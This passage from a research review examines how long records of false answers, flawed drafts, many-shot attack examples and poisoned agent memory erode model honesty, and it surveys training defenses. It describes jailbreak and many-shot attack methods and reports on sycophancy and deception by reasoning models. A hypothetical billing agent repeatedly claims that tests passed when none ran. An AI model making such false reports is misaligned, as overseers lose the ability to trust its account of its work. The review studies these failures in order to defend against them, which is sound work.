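Cheng and colleagues studied what the models took from the drafts using a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. With 1, 2, 5 and 8, one solution is (8 − 2) × (5 − 1). A failed draft might try (8 + 2) × (5 − 1), which makes 40. The researchers treated each expression as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one into another. In this example, the only change is from plus to minus. After reading a failed draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it than those they wrote without seeing it. They reused parts of the failed method even when they didn't copy the answer.

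Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when the draft was labelled as wrong and the model was warned not to copy it. Some models did badly even after working out that the draft was wrong. In runs where a model had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models recovered and could even do better than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. Selecting these runs should have made the models look better than they are, so a failure to spot the error probably doesn't explain GPT-OSS-20B's result.

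GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly read and revised its own previous attempt. When the researchers instead took the most common answer from many independent attempts, accuracy rose steadily. The previous attempts were in the model's own style, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the decline, as it might in tests that plant another model's text.

The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy on the contest problems after one wrong draft rose from about 21% to 28%, still less than half its accuracy with no draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

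### Why the results differ

Difficulty probably explains part of the difference. A model can recompute a small sum in one line, but it may fail a contest problem even with a fresh start, so a draft has more influence on the harder problem. However, it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24, and Qwen3-32B still solved only 43% of the make-24 puzzles after one wrong draft, compared with 78% with no draft.

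Whether old reasoning stays in the context also matters. The Qwen3 models in the addition test saw their earlier wrong totals but not the thinking behind them, while the drafts contained full worked solutions. When Sinha and colleagues left chain-of-thought working in the history of ordinary models, planted errors still hurt their performance. This fits the idea that keeping old reasoning in the context makes a model easier to mislead, but those models also lacked the same training in reasoning, which could be the real cause.

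A model can reuse little from a bare wrong total, but a worked solution gives it a method, a first step and some plausible intermediate results. Neither group compared bare answers with worked solutions on the same problems, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess. The drafts also addressed the question the model had to answer, as in the pigeonholing experiments, while the wrong totals came from earlier turns.

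If these explanations are right, a model that reasons before answering should fairly easily resist a record of fifty false answers about capital cities, given without any argument. A record could be much harder to resist if the assistant argues for each falsehood, or if the record includes the reasoning behind its lies.

### Bad text inside the reasoning

A model can recognise a bad line of reasoning and still be unable to abandon it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek R1. The models first judged whether a passage of reasoning was useful, and the larger ones almost always recognised when a passage was about a completely different question. The researchers then inserted the same kinds of passages at the start of each model's own reasoning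 and let the model continue from there.

Accuracy fell for every kind of unhelpful passage, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. When the passage was short and irrelevant, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short irrelevant passages. In 28 of the 30, the model had continued the irrelevant line of thought. In 29 of the 30, it had stopped at least once to reconsider, but it rechecked only the steps within the wrong problem.

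An explicit instruction to spot and correct mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted passage worked better, especially when the passage addressed the right question but contained errors. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. They had also found these on-topic but flawed passages the hardest to identify as bad. This is worrying for honesty because a plausible false argument is more like a flawed solution than an irrelevant passage.

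Yang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and artificially inserted text into their reasoning. But a record of dishonest answers could have the same effect without anyone editing the reasoning, if it makes the model's first thought false.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that reason about images, provides evidence from the opposite direction. On one reasoning-heavy task, giving a model back the reasoning it had written before the user applied pressure corrected most of its sycophantic answers. In these cases, the pressure had evidently changed the answer by changing the reasoning. Reasoning length had no consistent relationship with sycophancy, so letting a model think for longer is unlikely to be enough if its reasoning has already gone wrong.

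### Many wrong examples against more reasoning

OpenAI researchers tested whether reasoning helps a model resist many-shot prompts, although their examples contained wrong answers rather than lies (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). They gave arithmetic and competition problems to two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The prompt included a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled this block with worked examples of a wrong pattern, such as always answering 42, adding one to the correct answer or multiplying it by seven.

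The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This is the most encouraging result about long records, because reasoning overcame the repetition without any training against the attack.

Resistance didn't always improve steadily with more reasoning. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed with very little reasoning, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and failed again with more still. The researchers believe the model at first lacked the computation to follow the pattern. A little reasoning could likewise make a dishonest record more dangerous if the model needs to work out the truth before it can produce a convincing falsehood.

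The result may not carry over to honesty, because the model was explicitly told to ignore the examples, and a coding agent gets no such instruction about its own earlier reports. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open reasoning models and found that longer reasoning generally helped them ignore malicious instructions hidden in a document. The researchers attribute this mainly to the prompt, which told the models to ignore such instructions. Longer reasoning did not make the models noticeably better at refusing harmful requests, where the rule is less clear.

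Zaremba and colleagues also found no clear benefit from reasoning when they used many-shot prompts to elicit harmful material, though o1-preview and o1-mini were only slightly susceptible to begin with. They attribute this to ambiguity, since even people disagree about whether some answers break the rules. Plain factual lies are much less ambiguous, so reasoning might help more with them than with harmful requests. It might help less with flattery and selective omission, which are more ambiguous than plain lies.

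An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. In another test, the researchers combined 64 examples with a prompt designed to make the model think less. The combination worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

They measured how often the attacks succeeded, not the probability of each answer, so their results can't show whether reasoning raises the intercept of the many-shot power law or changes its exponent. Reasoning may also help some models more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If the same holds for honesty, reasoning would help least in models that are easily led into dishonest answers.

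### Does deliberation make models more honest?

In the most direct study of this question, reasoning made models more likely to recommend honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to choose between the honest and the deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences.

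The open models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, favoured honesty about 80% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the honest choice in most cases, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial thinking model, also became more honest when it reasoned.

The reasoning doesn't support the obvious explanation, that the models found good arguments for honesty. The researchers removed the decision from a sample of Gemma's reasoning and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess what Gemma had chosen. Gemini guessed correctly about 97% of the time when the choice was honest but only 53% of the time when it was deceptive, barely better than chance. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

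Yuan and colleagues propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. When they reworded the dilemma, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the model's activations, deceptive choices changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an immediate choice. In one Gemma model, runs of consecutive deceptive choices were shorter than runs of honest ones. On this account, reasoning disturbs the model enough to return it to its honest default.

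If this explanation is right, reasoning could return a model to dishonesty after a long dishonest record. The Bayesian account predicts that such a record makes a dishonest speaker the most likely source of the text, so the stable answer might be the false one. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, since they presented each dilemma on its own. They also measured what models recommend to someone else, and a model that recommends honesty might still lie about its own work.

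Reasoning models can also be more deceptive than other models when deception helps them. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes a test with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. Each player therefore gains by misleading the other about their next move. Reasoning models misrepresented their moves substantially more than other models did, and they seemed to recognise when deception was useful rather than deceiving indiscriminately. The difference may come from their extra training instead of the reasoning itself, but the result shows that models that reason more do not always lie less.

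The results for sycophancy are mixed too. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six older models factual and mathematical questions, then repeated the questions with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model switched to the user's answer on questions it had first answered correctly.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
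|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Five of the six models became less sycophantic with reasoning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in to the user about twice as often. When reasoning didn't prevent sycophancy, models supported the user's false suggestion with calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments. A user who saw such reasoning might well trust the answer more than a bare "yes, you're right".

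*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that plain chain-of-thought prompting often made sycophancy worse, while reinforcement learning on the reasoning reduced it. The addition test showed a similar contrast between prompted and trained reasoning. These results suggest that how a model has learned to reason matters more than whether it writes out its reasoning before answering.

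### The missing experiment

The experiment that would settle the question needs an open model whose reasoning researchers can read and switch off, such as one from the Qwen3 family. They would compare records of false and true answers at different lengths, as in the direct test proposed for many-shot prompts, and also vary three things:

- **The amount of reasoning**, from none to several thousand tokens.
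- **The form of the falsehoods**, either bare answers or answers with a plausible false argument.
- **The old reasoning**, which they would either delete or keep, including passages where the assistant plans to deceive.

They would score the reasoning and the final answer separately:

| Reasoning concludes | Final answer | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | True | The model resisted the record |
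| The truth | False | The model lied |
| A falsehood | False | The record affected the reasoning, and the model may be mistaken or lying |
| A falsehood | True | The answer did not depend on the stated reasoning |

Researchers could test how the record affects the final answer by taking reasoning that the model wrote after a record of true answers and inserting it after a record of false ones. If the final answer became true, the record must have acted mainly through the reasoning. If the answer stayed false, the record would be affecting it directly, and better reasoning alone wouldn't help. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length would test whether the extra computation helps by itself.

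If reasoning helps because the model recomputes each answer, its honesty should hardly change as the record grows, just as the thinking models' accuracy hardly changed in the addition test. Reasoning might instead only return the model to its default. In that case, honesty should hold until the record is long enough to change that default, after which longer reasoning would lead to more lies.

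## Can training make honesty hold against a long dishonest context?

Training can make a model far more resistant to bad examples in its context, at least when there are no more than a few dozen. But the main experiments used harmful answers, insults and mistakes, so it is less clear that training would help against lies.

The first results were discouraging. In 2024, Anil and colleagues tracked the many-shot power law during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, which made a harmful answer less likely at the start, but neither lowered the exponent, so added examples still weakened the models' resistance as fast as before. Reinforcement learning can also change how certain a model is of its answers in general, but the researchers found that this explained only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

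### Why a higher intercept only delays failure

Anil and colleagues then trained models against the attack. Each training conversation contained one to ten exchanges followed by a new question, and the target reply was always benign. The earlier questions, the earlier answers and the new question could each be benign or harmful, which made eight combinations. In tests with up to 30 examples, the trained model's intercept had risen but its exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, gave the same result, even when attack prompts made up half of the training mix.

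With an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, as in the earlier example, the model's failure would be delayed until the record contained C squared false answers. Failure here means that a false answer reaches a probability of 37% (1 nat).

| Intercept C | False answers needed | Tokens, at 100 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 6,400 |
| 16 | 256 | 25,600 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

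Delaying the failure is enough if the context window fills up first, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might suffice for models with a limited window. An 8,000-token window holds only 80 of these exchanges, so an intercept of 16 would protect the model. A million-token window would require an intercept of 100.

However, a 37% chance of a lie is a very lax standard. With an intercept of 100, the chance reaches 1% after about 470 false answers, which take up less than a twentieth of the million tokens. The intercept also depends on the rest of the prompt. In the original experiments, combining the examples with another jailbreak could lower it, which would undo some of the benefit of training. A user who insists on a false answer might well lower the intercept for lying too.

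Lowering the exponent would help much more. With the intercept still at 8, reducing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the number of false answers needed from 64 to more than a billion.

### Can training lower the exponent?

Later work suggests that it can. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Each attack example contained either 8 to 65 insults followed by a polite reply, or 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests followed by a refusal. In half of these, the researchers put the bad conversation inside the user's message and gave the speakers made-up labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue, included so that the model would still learn from harmless examples in a prompt.

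Two other models then judged whether its replies to the longest attacks were appropriate. These attacks contained 28 examples for the third source of harmful requests and 48 for the others. Where the judges disagreed, the table gives both figures.

| Attack | Appropriate before training | Appropriate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% |
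| Harmful requests, third source | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The resistance carried over to the second and third sources, which were not in the training data. Training also changed the power law. On logarithmic axes, the slope for insults went from −0.013 per doubling of the number of examples to +0.001, so adding examples no longer helped the attacker. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011. From this, the researchers projected that the attack would begin to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the model's context window.

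This shows that fine-tuning can change the exponent, but it doesn't overturn the 2024 result. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on attacks as long as those they tested, while Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested on attacks of up to 30. A model might learn to resist attacks of every length it was trained on and still fail when they are ten times as long. If training mainly makes a bad speaker less probable at the start, as Arora and colleagues' suppression experiments suggest, a long enough record of dishonest answers should override the training.

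Ackerman and Panickssery instead attribute the difference to the made-up labels, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also tried adding an internal signal that marked which text was the model's own and which was the user's, but it never reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

### Rewarding recovery from a bad start

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for giving a good answer despite a bad context. Nam and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a program could check each reply and reward only the correct ones. They planted wrong answers in the prompts, as in their pigeonholing tests, and the model had to disregard them to earn the reward. They also tried direct preference optimization with planted mistakes, and compared each method with the same training without planted mistakes.

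They report that adding planted mistakes to reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 43% when the test conversation contained three earlier mistakes by the assistant, and by 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer. For preference training, the gains were 34% and 35%. These are relative gains, averaged over three small models and six sets of questions. Averaging the accuracies in the paper's main table gives the same gains for the user's mistakes, but for the assistant's mistakes it gives only about 38% for reinforcement learning and 26% for preference training.

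The gains were also very uneven. The table shows average accuracy after three earlier mistakes by the assistant.

| Model | Logic, plain reinforcement learning | Logic, with planted mistakes | Social reasoning, plain reinforcement learning | Social reasoning, with planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.5% | 42.8% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.8% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
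| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 58.4% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

Qwen3, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on logic. About a fifth of the total gain behind the 60% figure for user mistakes comes from one comparison with a failed baseline. In that baseline, plain reinforcement learning had cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 72% to 14%.

Some of the benefit transferred to unseen tasks. For logic, the researchers trained only on ARC, yet Gemma scored 34% on the much harder GPQA science questions with planted mistakes in training and 4% without them. For social reasoning, they trained on questions about what people think and feel, and Gemma scored 57% instead of zero on a separate set about characters' motives.

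The training helped less when the models made the mistakes themselves. After three attempts at each GPQA question, Qwen3 scored 54% with this training and 53% without it, though Gemma gained eight points. Nam and colleagues point out that a model may fail to correct its own mistake because it couldn't solve the problem. This should be less of an obstacle to correcting lies, because a model that lies already represents the truth.

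The bad start can also be in the model's reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, made four models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. Their safety scores fell by 36% on average. The researchers then developed a training method called RECAP:

1. For a harmful request, they start the model's reasoning with text that leans towards complying.
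2. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, they start it with text that leans towards refusing.
3. The model finishes the reasoning and replies.
4. They reward only the final reply, and adjust the model only on the text it wrote itself.

The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sounded dangerous and 3,000 mathematics problems without planted reasoning. Peng and colleagues report average gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 12.3% on openly harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% in helpfulness on harmless requests, using two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models' mathematical ability did not decline. They also stayed safer on prompts without planted reasoning and resisted an attacker who repeatedly reset their reasoning to a harmful start.

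### Matching the answer from a clean context

Consistency training needs no answer key because it trains the model on its own answers. It assumes that a model often answers well until something irrelevant is added to the prompt, so the model's answer to the clean prompt can serve as the target for the altered one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

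One version matches outputs. The researchers fine-tune the model to repeat its answer to a clean question when the prompt also contains a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak. The other version matches activations, training the model to process the part that the two prompts share, usually the question at the end, as it would in the clean prompt. As a preliminary check, the researchers copied activations from clean prompts into altered ones. Gemma 2 2B then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

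The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off.

| Measure | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Complies with jailbreaks, first test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complies with jailbreaks, second test | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless but suspicious requests, first test | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
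| Answers harmless but suspicious requests, second test | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching outputs nearly eliminated compliance on the first jailbreak test, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Gemini improved only slightly on sycophancy because it already did well. Gemma 3 27B improved more, from 68% to about 80% with either method, and its general knowledge did not decline.

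The method suits some dishonest records better than others. If the record contains fifty false answers about capital cities, the clean prompt is just the question about Italy, and the model learns to answer "Rome" with or without the record. A coding agent's status report is harder, because without the history there is nothing to report. The clean version would have to keep the tool messages and remove only the false claims. The agent might then learn to report truthfully but not to mention its earlier false reports, since the clean history contains none.

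Irpan and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe if its clean answers were bad, so they kept only prompts where the model originally behaved well. To train honesty this way, developers would need to check that the clean answers were true.

### A training pair for honesty

The billing agent can serve as an example of what developers might train on. This time it makes 60 edits and falsely reports after each one that all 48 tests passed. When the developer asks for a status report, the model learns to reply:

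"I changed 60 files. I told you after each change that all 48 tests passed, but there is no test run in this session. Those reports were false. I recommend holding the release until I have run the tests."

The second history in the pair has the same edits and the same 60 reports, but its tool messages show a successful test run after every edit. The model learns to reply that all 48 tests passed. Without this history, training could teach the model to confess after any long run of good reports, even true ones. The two histories differ only in their tool messages, so the model has to check those messages.

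Wang and colleagues' example about the grinding brakes already trains a model to admit a lie in a short conversation. The longer pair would extend this to repeated lies, but several details matter:

- The training should adjust the model only on the final reply. Ackerman and Panickssery tried also training on the fake assistant's bad answers. This was very effective at flattening the curve, but they abandoned it because the model might learn the bad behaviour. Training on 60 false reports would carry the same risk.
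- The false reports should sound like the model being trained. Otherwise it might learn only to correct text in another model's voice.
- The target reply should come from a capable model, ideally the same one. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 90% to 66%.
- The number of false reports should vary widely, so that the model doesn't learn to expect a correction at one particular length.

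Some training examples could also begin in the middle of a new lie. Irpan and colleagues describe a 2024 method from Qi and colleagues that inserts refusals at random points in a harmful reply, so that a model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply. In a version for honesty, the reply might begin "All 60 fixes are in and all 48 tests", and the model would learn to continue "... I need to correct that, because I never ran them."

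RECAP could be adapted similarly. In the first history, the planted reasoning would begin, "The tests passed again, so I'll summarise the fixes." In the second, it would begin, "My earlier reports were probably false." The model would earn a reward only if it checked the tool messages and reported what they showed.

### Examples the model should still follow

A model that ignored every pattern in its context would resist a long record of dishonest answers, but it would be much less useful. People rely on examples to show a model the format they want, an unusual code or the style of a character, and some of these examples are deliberately false.

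| What the context contains | What the user asks next | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty wrong capitals, without explanation | The capital of Italy | Answer "Rome" |
| Fifty wrong capitals, requested for a quiz | A wrong option for Italy | Give a wrong city |
| A story with a lying butler | The next scene | Let the butler lie |
| The same story | Whether a poison in it is real | Answer truthfully |
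| Reviews with labels swapped under a stated code | The label for a new review | Follow the code |

Training only on cases like the one in the first row could teach the model never to continue a false pattern, even in the quiz and the story, where doing so is appropriate. The user in the first row might be playing an unannounced game, so it would be sensible for the model to answer "Rome", point out that the earlier answers were wrong and ask whether the user wanted wrong ones.

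The experiments give only partial evidence about this trade-off. Anil and colleagues found that after enough fine-tuning on benign replies, benign examples no longer made a benign answer more likely, apparently because the model had learned to give such answers without examples. This result doesn't show that the model could still learn something new from its context.

Ackerman and Panickssery gave their model up to 64 examples of strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching "odds" and "evens", without explaining the task. Fine-tuning made essentially no difference to how well the model did the task. After fine-tuning, the model refused fewer harmless requests, and its scores on a standard test of conversation did not change significantly.

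In long, harmless conversations, however, judges comparing replies side by side preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23% of the time. When they saw the fine-tuned replies alone, they considered them just as acceptable. The difference seems to be stylistic, and the researchers expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to reduce it.

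The best remedy seems to be training on both contexts the model should resist and contexts it should go along with. Irpan and colleagues included no examples aimed at preventing needless refusals, and Gemini began to refuse more harmless requests. RECAP trained models to overcome both reckless and overcautious reasoning, and they became safer and more helpful. For honesty, this suggests mixing dishonest records with quizzes, fiction, role-play and unusual codes, and rewarding the model for distinguishing the dishonest records from the rest. None of these experiments tested such a mixture.

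### Lengths and lies still to test

The longest record of bad examples in these tests contained 48.

| Training | Bad material in the test | Longest record tested |
|---|---|---|
| Benign replies to short attacks | Harmful answers | 30 examples |
| Benign replies to longer attacks, with made-up labels | Harmful answers and insults | 48 examples |
| Reinforcement learning with planted mistakes | Wrong answers | 3 earlier mistakes |
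| Consistency training | A user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak | 1 prompt |
| RECAP | Flawed reasoning | 1 reply, with repeated resets |

At a hundred tokens per exchange, 48 examples take up less than half a percent of a million-token window, so the effect of training on records of several hundred or several thousand examples is mostly guesswork. The models were also small or, like Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least a generation behind the best models of 2026. Companies may have trained newer models on longer records without publishing the results.

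None of the five experiments trained or tested a model on a record of deliberate lies. Plain lies about well-known facts would be the easiest to start with, because a program can check the answers. False reports about the model's own work are almost as easy to check if the record still includes the tool messages. Invented sources take more effort, since someone has to look for each one. Flattery and selective omission are the hardest, because there is often no single correct reply to reward, and a grader that gives flattery high scores would make the problem worse.

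A good experiment would train a model on records of up to 50 lies, then test it on records of 500 and 5,000 to measure whether the exponent had fallen. It would also leave at least one kind of dishonesty out of training, because a model that still names the right capital after 5,000 wrong answers might praise a bad business plan after 50 flattering reviews.

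## What happens when dishonest records enter agent memory or pass between agents?

A false report that an agent saves to memory can affect its work long after the original conversation ends. Memory systems also tend to drop the information a later reader would need to catch the falsehood, such as who wrote the record and what evidence supported it. Most of the experiments concern errors and bad advice, so they provide better evidence about how falsehoods spread than about how dishonesty does.

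### How a session becomes a memory

Agent memory consists of the records that an agent stores and later retrieves into its context. Designs differ, but a typical system works like this:

1. The agent does a task, and its context fills with instructions, replies and tool results.
2. A model, often the same one, writes a summary of what happened and perhaps a lesson for next time.
3. The system stores the text.
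4. When a new task arrives, the system looks for records of similar tasks.
5. It puts the best matches into the new context.

To find similar tasks, the system usually turns each task description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The formula does not depend on whether a record is true, so a false report about refunds scores as high as a true one if the two tasks have the same description.

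Each step can lose something that a later reader would need:

| Step | What the system keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Every reply and tool result | Nothing yet |
| Summarising | The main claims and lessons | The tool results behind the claims, and any doubts |
| Storing | The text, perhaps with a date | Who wrote it, and whether anyone checked it |
| Retrieving | The records most like the new task | A correction saved under a different task |
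| Placing in context | The text under some heading | Whether it is a fact, an example or an instruction |

The last step can give a record authority it didn't have before. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested agents that drew guidance from their own past runs and placed it in their system prompt. The prompt included a note on where the guidance came from. Without that note, an agent's guess about what had worked would look like an instruction from the developer.

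### A false report in three sessions

Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example has a memory of this kind. In the first session it edits three files, runs no tests and reports that all 48 tests pass. The system saves a summary: "Fixed rounding, currency conversion and refunds. All 48 tests pass." It doesn't save the tool messages, which would show that no test ran.

In the second session, the developer asks for a discount feature. The system retrieves the summary because both tasks concern the billing program. The agent edits one file and reports, "Discounts added. All 48 tests still pass." This time the summary includes a lesson: "Small edits to the billing program don't break the tests, so a full run isn't needed."

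In the third session, the developer asks for a new tax rate. The system retrieves both summaries and the lesson. The agent changes the rate, follows the lesson and reports that the test suite is green.

A second agent, which handles releases, then reads the shared memory. It finds three sessions with all 48 tests recorded as passed, writes "Tests passed in three consecutive sessions" and publishes the program.

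The first report may well have been a lie, because the agent's context showed that no test had run. The release agent is making an honest mistake, because everything in its context indicates that the tests passed. A lie detector applied to the release agent should therefore find nothing wrong.

The release agent is also likely to be too confident. Suppose it starts with even odds that the program works, and each report of passing tests is ten times as likely if the program works as if it doesn't. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 1,000 to one. But the second and third reports relied on the first, so all three should count for no more than one report, and the odds should be at most 10 to one.

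### Agents follow the records they retrieve

The best evidence that bad records damage later work comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. For each new task, the system retrieved one to four past tasks, with the agent's work on them, and presented them as worked examples.

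Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the retrieved output too. They call this experience-following. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The researchers therefore also varied which records the agents could save, comparing a fixed set of starting records with three rules for adding new ones.

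| Records in memory | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Plus everything the agent did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Plus work that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Plus work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital agent that saved everything ended up with 2,411 records and did worse than it had with the original 100. The version that saved only correct work had fewer than half as many records and was three times as accurate. The network agent's performance hardly changed, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

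Approval by a model had mixed results. For the hospital agent, the check was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. This worked surprisingly well, presumably because many failed runs ended before the agent gave that signal. The same check would be useless against the billing agent, which declares success every time. A separate model judged the driving agent's work, but that agent still did worse than it had with the starting records alone.

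The researchers also retrieved the same driving records but replaced the agent's past output with correct paths. Performance improved at once. When the agent had saved everything, or everything a model approved, the performance gap between the real and corrected memories widened as it did more tasks, as we'd expect if errors were passing from one task to the next. The researchers also added random noise to the starting records and saved nothing new. Performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, so bad records do harm even when the agent's new mistakes don't go back into memory.

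These were errors, and nobody checked whether the agents represented the correct answer while giving a wrong one. An agent could copy a bad driving path without any tendency to misreport its work.

The context also contains far fewer examples than in many-shot jailbreaking. A memory of 2,411 records still adds at most four to each prompt, so the many-shot power law doesn't predict the effect well here. But the system chooses the records that most resemble the current task, which are the ones the agent is most likely to copy. If 20% of the records are false and the system picks four at random, the chance of getting at least one false record is 59%. In practice, false reports about one project would probably cluster, so an agent might retrieve four of them whenever it worked on the billing program and none otherwise.

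### Rules that survive deletion

If a developer deletes the bad lesson from the billing agent's memory, the record of the third session still shows an agent that skipped the tests and apparently succeeded. When a model next draws lessons from past sessions, it may read that record and write the same lesson again, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call error reproduction. Any lessons that a model has already derived from the deleted one also remain.

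The researchers compared two kinds of material in agent memory. One was records of what the agent did and how the task turned out, and the other was rules or summaries inferred from those records. Three open models worked on simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments. After ten rounds of work and memory updates, the researchers tested the agents on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and type of task, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with only the records, 49.0% with only the inferred rules or summaries, and 49.3% with both.

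Agents with any of the three memories did better on average than agents with no memory, which scored about 41% on the same tasks. The paper's title therefore overstates the problem, although memory sometimes lowered performance. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, for example, succeeded on 9.4% of the science tasks without a memory and 7.2% with a memory containing both kinds of material.

In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task, and the researchers either discarded it or stored it for later use. Storing it reduced success in all four settings. Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks fell from 54.7% when the guidance was discarded to 26.7% when it was stored. The rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

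This comparison shows that stored guidance can do harm, but not that bad rules produce new bad rules. To look for that effect, the researchers flagged a rule as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. However, difficult tasks could produce both a bad rule and a bad descendant, and the paper gives no group sizes. The researchers therefore claim only an association.

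### A record to consult or an example to follow

How a system presents a retrieved record can matter as much as the record's content. In earlier experiments, Liu and colleagues wrote the harmful context into the prompt by hand. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with a working retrieval system whose collection was half harmful documents and half safe ones on the same subjects.

For each of 24 questions about finance and 24 about extreme sports, the system retrieved eight documents. The researchers gave Gemini the same eight documents in two ways, as evidence to consult or as behavior to continue. They didn't tell it to answer safely or to ignore bad material.

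| Subject | Harmful share of retrieved documents | Unsafe answers, documents as evidence | Unsafe answers, documents as conduct to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 26% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Extreme sports | 46% | 2.6% | 54.5% |

Under the second presentation, the share of unsafe answers was fairly close to the share of harmful documents, as if Gemini were imitating a typical document from the set. With only two subjects, this could easily be a coincidence.

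The result is a concern for agents whose memory stores past work as worked examples, as in the systems Xiong and colleagues tested. A worked example is much more like earlier behavior for the model to continue than like evidence for it to assess. The same false report would probably do more harm as an example of how to finish a billing task than as a search result.

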